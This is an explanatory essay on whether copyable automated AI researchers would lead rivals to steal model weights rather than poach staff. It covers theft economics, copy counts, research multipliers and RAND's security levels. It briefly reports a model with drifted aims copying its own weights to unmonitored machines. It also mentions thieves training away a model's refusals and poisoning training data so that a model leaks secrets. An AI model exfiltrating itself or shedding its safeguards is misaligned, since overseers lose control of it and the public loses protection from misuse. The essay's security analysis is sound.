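# Copyable AI researchers: does competition shift from poaching talent to stealing model weights?

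## What is a copyable AI researcher, and why would it change what rivals try to take?

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the work of an AI researcher: it proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and judges the results. As of November 2026 no such system exists in full, but AI companies are working towards one and already give their models a large part of the job. These companies acquire one another's know-how partly by poaching staff, who bring some of what they know with them. Unlike a person, an automated researcher would be software, so a company that had one could copy it, and so could anyone who stole it. Whether rivals would then turn from poaching staff to stealing files depends on what the files contain and what else is needed to use them.

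Larch, an invented company, builds AI models. It trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights stay fixed after training, and Larch can store them as a file and copy it like any other. The model is closed-weight if Larch keeps the file to itself and sells access to the model over the internet, and open-weight if Larch posts the file for anyone to download. The best models tend to be closed-weight, though the gap is not large on every measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers, the top closed-weight model was 3.3% ahead of the top open-weight one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These votes are a weak guide to how well a model can do research.

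A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run from the same weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Besides weights, Larch has algorithmic insights, tooling and chips. The algorithmic insights are techniques its staff have found that make models better or cheaper, such as a way to get the same result from half the training. Each can exist in code, in a document or in somebody's head. Tooling is the software around a model that lets it do research, including training code, test suites, experiment logs, stored memory and the agent frameworks through which it runs commands. Larch uses some of its chips to run the copies and others to test the copies' ideas, often by training a new model.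 The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. If Larch had ten thousand copies but very little experiment compute, most of them would be waiting to test their ideas.

### A person and a file

Suppose a rival hires Larch's best researcher. Larch loses her, and the rival gains her and whatever she remembers. She took years to train, can work in only one place at a time, and may later leave the rival too.

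Suppose instead that the rival obtains the weights of Larch's automated researcher. Larch still has its own file and may not notice for some time that the rival has one too. The rival can duplicate the file in hours. Every copy starts with the same skills and the same blind spots, which is a drawback if the work needs differing views. None of the copies can resign, with one possible exception. Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* includes the model itself in its list of possible thieves, since a system whose aims had drifted from its developer's might copy its own weights to machines that the developer does not monitor.

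Firms today are short of talent because good people are scarce and slow to train. In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that once the talent is an AI, the cost of filling a role falls to the cost of the computing power the AI uses, and a firm's workforce is limited by its supply of chips. A firm could also afford to train the AI far more deeply than any employee, in several sciences and all of the firm's own code, because the cost would be spread across thousands of copies.

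If training a model costs *F* and the chips to run one copy for a year cost *c*, then each of *N* copies costs *F*/*N* + *c* in the first year, which approaches *c* as *N* grows. Human researchers don't get cheaper in this way, because each one has to be educated separately. A thief who spends *T* on stealing the model pays *T*/*N* + *c* per copy, so the theft saves *F* − *T* in total, however many copies the thief has the chips to run. The case for stealing a model therefore gets stronger as training gets more expensive.

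Patel writes that a firm could copy whole teams as well as single workers, and set a team that works well together on a thousand projects. It could also fold what each copy learns back into a central model, so that every copy learns it. He argues that if labour is trivial to copy, intellectual property becomes more valuable because it remains scarce. General Motors can poach as many Tesla engineers as it likes, he writes, but without theft it cannot get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving used to train it.

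That example includes a model and a body of data, and only the model is a weights file. So Patel's essay supports a somewhat looser claim than "steal the weights", namely that firms would guard specialised knowledge in whatever form it takes. The essay is a careful thought experiment about AI that can do nearly anything a person can, which is some way beyond the systems of 2026, and Patel says he is 25% sure that the picture is roughly right.

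### The argument in steps, with what each one assumes

The case for expecting rivals to turn from people to weights runs like this.

1. Research ability moves out of people and into weights and tooling. This assumes that what makes a researcher good is something that Larch can train into a model or write into the software around it. Some of it may be tacit knowledge, skill that its holder uses but has not written down and that passes on mainly through working together. If the model never acquires that skill, part of the researcher stays behind with the staff.

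2. Whoever holds the file holds the workforce. This assumes that the holder has chips to run the copies and experiment compute to test their ideas. It also assumes that the model works about as well away from Larch, without Larch's tooling and without the people who know how to direct it.

3. So rivals go after the file and not the person. This assumes that they can get at the file, and that no easier road leads to the same place. A rival might download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, or train its own model on the answers that Larch's model gives to paying customers (distillation), or simply go on hiring. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much money if open-weight models trail the best ones by only a couple of months.

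The third step also rests on an unstated assumption about who the rival is. A competing company can lawfully offer Larch's researcher a job, but taking the file would be a crime, and the company would struggle to explain its sudden progress. A foreign intelligence service has fewer such worries. States may therefore turn to stealing weights while companies continue poaching much as before.

Each step can also fail without the others. If automated researchers worked very well but Larch guarded its weights well enough, rivals would want the weights but would still spend their money on hiring people, because they couldn't get the weights.

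### The stolen researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most dramatic version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on where AI was heading. He wrote that one scenario perhaps kept him awake more than any other. In it, an American company has trained a model that can do AI research and is close to an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. China or another adversary then steals the weights and immediately uses the model for its own AI research. The American lead vanishes, even if the adversary had been far behind, and both sides race with no time for safety work that either might have wanted to do.

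The value of stolen weights depends on when they are stolen. Aschenbrenner conceded that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year, would do little for China without the recipe behind them. A thief who steals an ordinary model gets a product that soon becomes outdated. A model that does research can help build its own successor, so stealing it would give the thief some of the ability to keep improving, as well as the current state of the art.

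Aschenbrenner made this forecast in 2024, when he thought that AGI, meaning AI at about the level of a capable person across most work, was a real possibility in three to four years. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in mid-2026. He described the theft as his worst fear but gave no probability for it, and he was writing to persuade Americans to spend heavily on security. He also assumed that the thief would have the necessary chips, because he believed China might well build more data centres than the United States.

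In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner named weights and algorithmic secrets as the two assets to protect, and called the secrets arguably more important for the time being. He estimated that they could help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Some of the secrets were in people's heads, and he worried that a Chinese company could offer any of those people $100 million to move. So although weight theft alarmed him, he thought in 2024 that hiring was already a threat and that weight theft would matter most later.

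### How far automation has come

Most of the evidence on whether copyable AI researchers exist yet comes from the companies themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complained in *When AI Builds AI* that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

Anthropic's index is the most detailed of these. It grades work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

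OpenAI makes a similar claim about itself. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026) it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. It is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, a date repeated in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

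Outside tests have been less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and newer models have since come out, but the pattern fits the companies' own accounts, in which the models are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

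The research multiplier is the speed of a developer's AI research with AI help divided by its speed without it. A share of tasks does not measure this speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a closely related threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the doubling be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

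In August 2026 Anthropic did not believe that its models had reached this line. But METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, and in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the line. METR published its main findings the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the present speed-up to AI.

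Five days later Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

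METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its estimate covers well-specified tasks of the kind benchmarks can score. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the finding and considers it alarming, but grants that the results for public models alone could also reflect a single jump with the Mythos models and no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against that reading. Staff reports are even harder to use. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If progress only doubled, either the polls overstate the gain or something other than staff labour determines much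 of the pace.

How AI speeds up research matters as much to the argument about theft as the size of the speed-up. METR heard that AI accelerates Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work playing a small part so far. A thief who took the weights today could use them to make good researchers faster, but would still need the researchers. The second step of the argument, that the weights can do the work of a research staff, is therefore not yet true.

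Most of the gain, however, comes from models that Anthropic has not released. A rival cannot rent these models or train on their answers, so it would have to steal one to get it. Banerjee singles out unreleased models that speed up research as the kind of target with decent value to a thief.

Anthropic seems to think it has to guard both its knowledge and its model weights. It removed from the public version of METR's assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because, as METR quotes it, this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This knowledge fits in a report of about a hundred pages, and a departing employee could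 remember some of it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic also planned to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal by the time its pace doubled.

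## What would a rival gain from stolen weights, and how many copies could it run?

A thief with Larch's weights can run the model without Larch's safeguards, sell the weights, sell access to the model, or use it for AI research. A few copies may be enough for a thief who wants to run the model without safeguards. Research takes many more, so its value to the thief depends on how many copies the thief's chips can run and how much those copies add to the research.

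### What a thief can do with the file

Larch trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors what its customers ask for. A thief can avoid both safeguards by running the model on its own machines, where Larch can't see how it is used, and removing the refusals with some further training. Banerjee gives mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as examples of what might follow.

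Selling the stolen weights looks less attractive. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more, but he expects only countries racing to build AGI to want them. Such a buyer would struggle to make the money back and would learn little from the weights about how to build the next model.

A thief who sold access to the model would have to compete with its developer on price. Banerjee argues that Russia, for example, has too few chips and too small an operation to undercut OpenAI. An unreleased model that gave better value than anything on sale would be an exception, but he assumes the developer would then release its own best model and win the customers back, unless corporate bureaucracy slowed it down.

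Selling access would also expose the thief. A developer can train a model to give an unusual response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspects. Posting the weights publicly carries the same risk. Banerjee can imagine hackers doing that out of ideology, but he thinks a state would avoid it because of the diplomatic consequences.

A rival that uses a stolen model for its own research has no customers and can keep the theft quiet. Banerjee sees the largest gain here, provided the model is unreleased and good at research. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI is using a GPT-8 internally that has a research multiplier of 5. A country that stole it could speed up its own AI research fivefold, which would make it far easier to overtake the leader. The 5 is illustrative, not an estimate, and Banerjee describes his post as hastily written.

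A rival that steals a model's weights gets the product of many costly inputs without paying for them, according to Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, a US policy research institute. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he cited estimates that the computing power needed to produce the weights cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A developer also needs an enormous body of training data, algorithmic improvements, and staff and infrastructure that are not included in those estimates. Running the finished model was cheap by comparison, usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

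Nevo's argument is about what a thief saves by stealing a model, rather than what it can do next, which is Banerjee's subject. A few hundred million dollars is not much to a large state, so the time saved matters more to it than the money. Nevo thought a stolen model might save an attacker years. He gave no calculation, and he was speaking in 2024, when open-weight models were further behind the best closed ones than they are now.

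### Counting the copies

The number of copies a thief can run depends partly on how much computation each copy needs. A model's parameters are the numbers in its weights file. Many recent models use only some of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. To write a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter. A copy with *P* active parameters that writes *s* tokens per second therefore needs about 2 × *P* × *s* operations per second.

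A thief with *C* chips, each capable of *F* operations per second, never gets the full *C* × *F* out of them. If *u* is the share that it does get (the utilisation), the number of copies is

*N* = (*C* × *F* × *u*) / (2 × *P* × *s*).

A thief with 10,000 chips could run 50,000 copies of a stolen model, or five per chip, if the model has 200 billion active parameters and each copy writes 50 tokens per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 10% utilisation, the chips supply 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, and each copy needs 2 × 10¹³. With 1,000 chips, the thief could run 5,000 copies. The larger figure is somewhat more than the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform.

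Ten thousand chips is a modest number for a state. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, so the thief in the example needs 0.05% of the total. Smugglers alone may have brought far more than that into China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of the country's computing power.

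The speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is about right for an H100 working at ordinary precision, and newer chips are faster. The figure of 200 billion active parameters is closer to a guess, because the leading closed-weight developers don't publish theirs. Open-weight models can use far fewer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which Epoch AI lists, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. The same 10,000 chips would run about 450,000 copies of a model like that.

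Utilisation is the weakest assumption, because memory often limits a chip before arithmetic does. An agent works with a long record of what it has read and done, which the chip has to keep in memory while the agent is active. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that old text of this kind makes up more than 85% of the tokens that agents process on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Suppose a chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, the weights take up half of it, and each agent's record fills 20 gigabytes. The chip then has room for three and a half agents on average, however fast it calculates.

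Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, directly measures how many agents a system can serve at once with each running at or above a set speed, so there is no need to guess. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip on its newer GB300 and 1.4 on its older H200. Ten thousand chips would therefore run 575,000 agents or 14,000, depending on which kind the thief had. Running 50,000 agents would take less than one megawatt of power with the newer chips and about 19 megawatts with the older ones.

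The GB300 may outperform the H200 by less than forty-one to one, since NVIDIA has an interest in making its new chips look good. Artificial Analysis cautions that its own staff configured the H200 system, so it may have more room for improvement than systems tuned by a vendor. On Epoch AI's index, which assumes that every agent keeps 262,000 tokens in memory, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's figures. Those figures come from a model of the hardware, and when Epoch checked the model against Kimi K3, a GB300 produced only about half of the predicted output.

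If a GB300 runs 57.5 agents and is equivalent to eight H200s, an H200 should run about seven. This estimate is close to the formula's five per chip, though it mixes two different workloads. So 50,000 copies is a reasonable figure for a thief with 10,000 older chips. A thief with the newest chips, which US export controls are meant to keep from China, could run several times as many.

The number of copies the leader can run will also grow. In the same Russian report, the world's capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, mostly because of the new generation of chips. Epoch expects slower growth from here. A thief that can't buy new chips falls further behind each year in the number of copies it can run.

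A rival could also run fewer copies at higher speed. The formula gives the same answer for 50,000 copies at 50 tokens per second as for 5,000 at 500, although in practice fast copies use chips less efficiently. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The forecast counts 500 words per second as 50 times human speed. By that standard, a copy writing 50 tokens per second thinks about four times as fast as a person, and it can work around the clock.

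All this makes running a stolen model more expensive than Nevo's half a cent suggests. At 50 tokens per second, a copy writes 4.3 million tokens a day, which would cost up to $22 at his price. Fifty thousand copies would cost up to $1.1 million a day, or around $390 million a year, about twice his figure for the cost of training Gemini Ultra. His point holds for a thief who wants to ask the model a few dangerous questions, but using it as a research staff would be expensive.

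### Why 50,000 copies are not 50,000 researchers

Suppose Larch could clone its best researcher. There is a good argument that the clones would be worth more than new hires. Larch hires from a limited pool of talent, so each new hire is likely to be weaker than the last, whereas every clone would be as good as the original. The clones would start with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and pursue different research.

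A lab staffed entirely by copies of one researcher would have nobody to point out the blind spots they all shared. Science often advances through arguments between people who see a problem differently. The first two or three copies might each add nearly as much as the original did, but the ten-thousandth would probably add very little.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, is closer to the second view, at least for present models. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of a model have highly correlated biases, so they tend to make the same mistakes. He expects this to change eventually, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain and could train copies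 to think differently.

His larger argument would apply even to copies that thought differently. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because the discoveries have already been made. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some of the work also has to happen in order. Each step of a training run depends on earlier steps, and extra chips allow more runs at once without making any one of them finish sooner.

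Copies do have some advantages over a human team of the same size. They can start with identical knowledge of a project and share code and experiment logs without years of education, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain in how many can work together. He doesn't claim to know the limit and says hardly anyone has studied it. One experiment he proposes is to give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

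The limited evidence available suggests that results don't grow in proportion to the number of copies. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. He accepts that large groups of agents can do remarkable things, such as the 88-hour run of about 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But he argues that extra agents mainly help solve many problems faster, and help much less with problems too hard for one agent.

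Diminishing returns are often modeled as output growing with the number of copies raised to a power below 1. Naam notes that doubling output takes four times as many copies if the power is 0.5, and 32 times as many if it is 0.2. OpenAI's figures imply a power of about 0.1, at which doubling output takes about a thousand times as many copies. This estimate is rough because the figures measure tokens rather than copies, and the number of experiments may have stayed low because no chips were left to run more.

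Economic models of AI research often assume much better returns. In one that Naam cites, by Alan Chan and colleagues, the rate of software improvement rises 2.6 times whenever research labour doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after full automation, developers could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today, which would make progress much faster.

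Diminishing returns to running more copies make the stolen workforce less valuable, but they also make a shortage of chips matter less. Suppose the leader runs 50,000 copies and the thief only 5,000. If output grows in proportion to copies, the thief gets a tenth of the leader's output. If output grows as the 0.2 power of the number of copies, the thief gets 63%. Anyone who thinks that large numbers of agents add little should therefore also think that a thief with few chips could get most of the leader's benefit.

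Experiment compute changes this, because the thief has to test the copies' ideas as well as run the copies. How far a shortage of it slows research depends on whether good ideas can stand in for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard economic formula in which they can do so only in part. Let *K* be experiment compute and *L* research labour, both measured against the leader's level before AI began to help. With equal weight on each, the formula is

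pace = (½*K*^−0.2 + ½*L*^−0.2)^−5.

If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the pace approaches 2⁵ = 32, which matches Forethought's ceiling of roughly 30. Ten times the labour gives a pace of 2.8, a hundred times gives 6, and a thousand times gives about 10. The exponent of −0.2 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for AI research with this much labour. A small change in it changes the ceiling a lot.

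If the thief has a tenth of the leader's experiment compute, its pace before the theft is 0.28. If the stolen model then raises its research labour to the leader's hundredfold level, its pace rises to about 1.0, while the leader's is 6. The theft makes the thief's research almost four times as fast, but still only about a sixth as fast as the leader's. In this model of research pace, a shortage of chips for experiments slows a thief much more than a shortage of chips for copies.

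### Does a theft erase the lead?

Aschenbrenner feared that the American lead would vanish once an adversary had the weights. To see what that would take, suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace without AI help. The leader has a research multiplier of 3, while its rival has no AI help and so a multiplier of 1. Over the next six months, the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress. The rival's progress depends on whether it steals the model and what it can do with the stolen copy.

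| Over six months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 18 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Theft, and the rival also reaches 3 | 18 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Theft, but scarce chips hold the rival to 2 | 18 months | 12 months | 18 months |

The theft stops or slows the gap's growth, but the gap never falls below the original 12 months. On the day of the theft, the thief has a model as good as the leader's, but it still has to work out for itself how to build the successor. It falls behind again when the leader finishes its next model.

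If the thief also took the know-how, the gap would start at zero. After six months, it would still be zero if the thief reached a multiplier of 3, but it would have grown to six months if the thief reached only 2. The example leaves out that catching up is easier than leading, which might let the thief close some of the gap. The thief knows which results are possible, and the stolen model may be able to rediscover some of the techniques used to build it.

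The thief's gain, in months of ordinary progress, is the difference between the stolen model's multiplier and the thief's previous one, multiplied by the months of use. If the multiplier rises from 1 to 3, six months of use gain the thief 12 months. With Banerjee's multiplier of 5, the gain would be 24 months. METR's estimate for Anthropic was lower, at about 2, and METR acknowledged that the true figure might be 1.3. At 1.3, a thief who started from 1 and had enough chips would gain less than two months from six months of use, which is little for a major intelligence operation.

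Few serious rivals would start from a multiplier of 1, however. A company or a state can already use open-weight models in its research, and can often rent the best closed ones. If these give it a multiplier of 2, over six months a stolen model with a multiplier of 3 would gain it six extra months of progress, not 12.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

The main objection is that anyone who waits a little can get a model nearly as good for free. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A rival that stole a newly released model would, on average, have had it for about four months before it could download one as capable.

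The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, published in October. Epoch has no such figure for AI research, the skill that matters most here.

The lead among closed models also changes quickly. In the scores that Epoch published in May 2026, it changed four times in seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 led from August 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November. OpenAI retook the lead in December with GPT-5.2. Google took it back in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro but held it for only two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Some of these changes may be noise, since three of the four margins were about a point or less and each score is uncertain by several points. Either way, a thief who stole the best released model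 would soon have found a better one on sale from another company.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has also dropped, by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A thief who hoped to sell access to a stolen model would see the going rate roughly halve every three months.

Stolen weights lose their value for research differently. In the earlier example, the thief matched the leader's multiplier of 3 and stayed 12 months behind. If the leader's next model raises its multiplier to 5 while the thief is still using the old one, the gap doubles to 24 months over the following half-year. The thief can avoid this by building its own successor in time or by stealing again.

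But Epoch measured the lag against released models, and a thief would most want one that the developer has kept to itself. Suppose Larch uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equal appears four months after that. A thief who took the weights on the first day would have the model seven months before it could download an equal, and for the first three of those months nobody outside Larch could even rent it. If the stolen model raised the thief's multiplier from 2 to 3, the thief would gain an extra seven months of ordinary progress over that period. If Larch never released the model, the four-month lag might be an underestimate, because rivals couldn't train their own models on its answers.

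The length of that internal period therefore matters a great deal, and developers control it. If a company holds back its best research model for a year, whether for safety or to keep the advantage for itself, stolen weights stay valuable for longer. Releasing everything within weeks leaves a company with less to lose from any one theft, but it also gives away more to everyone else.

How fast stolen weights lose value also depends on what the thief wants them for. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo accepted that the arrival of better models matters if the worry is competition between countries. He was more concerned about someone using a model to do something terrible, and a model that can help with that remains just as dangerous after its developer releases a better one.

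Timing matters more to a thief who wants to speed up its research. Banerjee points out that developers would tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. An attacker who expected only one would do better to stay hidden in Larch's network and wait for a model with a high multiplier than to take the model Larch already sells.

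## What do the weights leave out?

An intruder who has waited in Larch's network for the right model could steal more than the model's weights. The weights would let the thief run the model, but Larch also has the knowledge it used to build the model and will need to build the next one. Much of that knowledge is in other files, and some of it is only in people's heads.

### What the file shows

A weights file holds many arrays of numbers, usually labeled. Their number and sizes show how many layers the model has and how wide each layer is. A thief therefore learns much of the architecture, the model's basic design, just by opening the file, but may need Larch's code or some trial and error to get the order of the calculations right. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues agree in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques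 behind them.

The file doesn't include the training recipe, which covers the data Larch used and in what order, how strongly each step adjusted the weights, and how Larch scored the model's answers in the later stages. Two companies could follow different recipes and end up with files of the same shape. The file also leaves out the training data, although a model can often reproduce fragments of it. The tooling is missing too. A thief can download or write an agent framework, but Larch's model may work best with the one Larch built for it.

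Records of failed experiments are easy to overlook. Suppose Larch tests ten changes to its recipe and keeps the one that works. A rival that knows which change worked can confirm it with a single test, while a rival trying them in random order needs five or six tests on average. RAND's researchers sorted their experts' remarks into themes, and the one on insights included the importance of knowing what does not work.

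DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, not counting earlier research and experiments. Anyone can download V3, but they get only the product of the final run. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Not all of the difference went on experiments for V3, since a company also uses its hardware for other models and for customers, but the final run was clearly a small part of the work.

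The file also lacks the judgement of the people who decided what Larch should work on. A stolen automated researcher could propose its own experiments, but the models of 2026 have been better at carrying out research than at judging it.

A thief who doesn't know the latest techniques can compensate with more computing power. According to an estimate in the RAND study, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief whose techniques are two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power as Larch to train an equally good successor. Studying the stolen architecture would close some of that gap.

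### RAND's study of insights

RAND published the study in July 2026 as a companion to its earlier report on protecting weights. It defines algorithmic insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them cheaper or more capable. The definition covers the idea and its implementation in code. It excludes computing power, raw data, finished models and anything already public, unless a company has built it into something proprietary.

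Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights into three categories by when a developer uses them. Training-time insights include new architectures, better ways of adjusting the weights, data-cleaning methods, and scaling laws, which predict how performance will improve with more data and computing power. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model run faster or perform better, for instance by letting a small model draft text for a large one to check. Software that lets a model use tools appears in two of the categories, which suggests that the boundaries are loose.

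Four properties determine how easily an insight leaks. A small, simple idea is easier to take than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight that hundreds of engineers need for their work can leak through more people than one known only to a small team. Whether an insight is in code, on a slide or in someone's memory determines which methods of theft could work. Outsiders can guess some insights from a model's behavior, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

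An insight's value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other models and hardware, and how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it. The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough that somebody could have leaked it in a phone call.

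To work out how thieves might steal insights, RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time. The experts judged whether each method of attack was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and the researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length. The researchers then compared the scores for attacks with those for defences to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or stricter than necessary.

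The resulting list has 44 methods of attack in nine categories, and 38 of the methods come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Three of the six new ones involve watching or listening, whether from outside a building, from inside it, or over someone's shoulder. The other three are the knowledge that former employees take with them, conversations that a spy steers so the other person unknowingly reveals something, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

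The experts worried most about human intelligence, the use of people to get information. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction and helping an agent get hired by the company. But much of the danger doesn't involve spies, because researchers talk about their work at conferences and parties. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

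These are judgements about what could happen, not a count of past incidents. The panel also leaned heavily towards security, with three of its 20 members specialising in human-intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. That doesn't make their main worry wrong, but a panel of AI researchers might have judged differently how much a rival could learn from a casual conversation.

### Guarding knowledge and guarding a file

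Size protects weights from some kinds of theft that work on insights. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a crisp packet, that vibrated with the sound. A few overheard sentences may be enough to steal an insight. A large model's weights are too big to steal that way, so eavesdropping could at most be a step in a longer operation, perhaps a way to learn a password.

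A developer can also decide where the weights go. At the second of RAND's five levels of weight security and above, weights stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights in this way is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible, because the staff who use them need them in documents, code and conversation. RAND proposes dividing the knowledge into compartments, so that a thief who breaks into one, or recruits someone who works there, doesn't get the rest.

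The study defines five security levels for insights, and these divisions become stricter at each level. Each level includes the ones below it and builds on the corresponding protections for weights, partly because stolen weights would reveal some insights.

| Level | Attacker | Some of what it adds for insights |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | Intrusion detection; experimental models off the public internet |
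| ISL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | Sensitive research only for teams that need it; limits on training models with insights |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Formal compartments with codewords; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices |
| ISL4 | Leading state, standard operation | Separate encryption for each compartment; strict travel rules; no AI coding assistants that run on outside servers |
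| ISL5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | Separate buildings and suppliers; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The study describes an invented Dr Chen, who works in one compartment and needs a result from another. At ISL5 she can't ask a colleague in the other compartment, because she doesn't know who works there. She sends her request through administrators who may not see technical content. Two researchers in the other compartment write a summary without the sensitive details, and a security officer checks it. Someone then carries it on a storage device to a handover point, under a rule that two people must be present.

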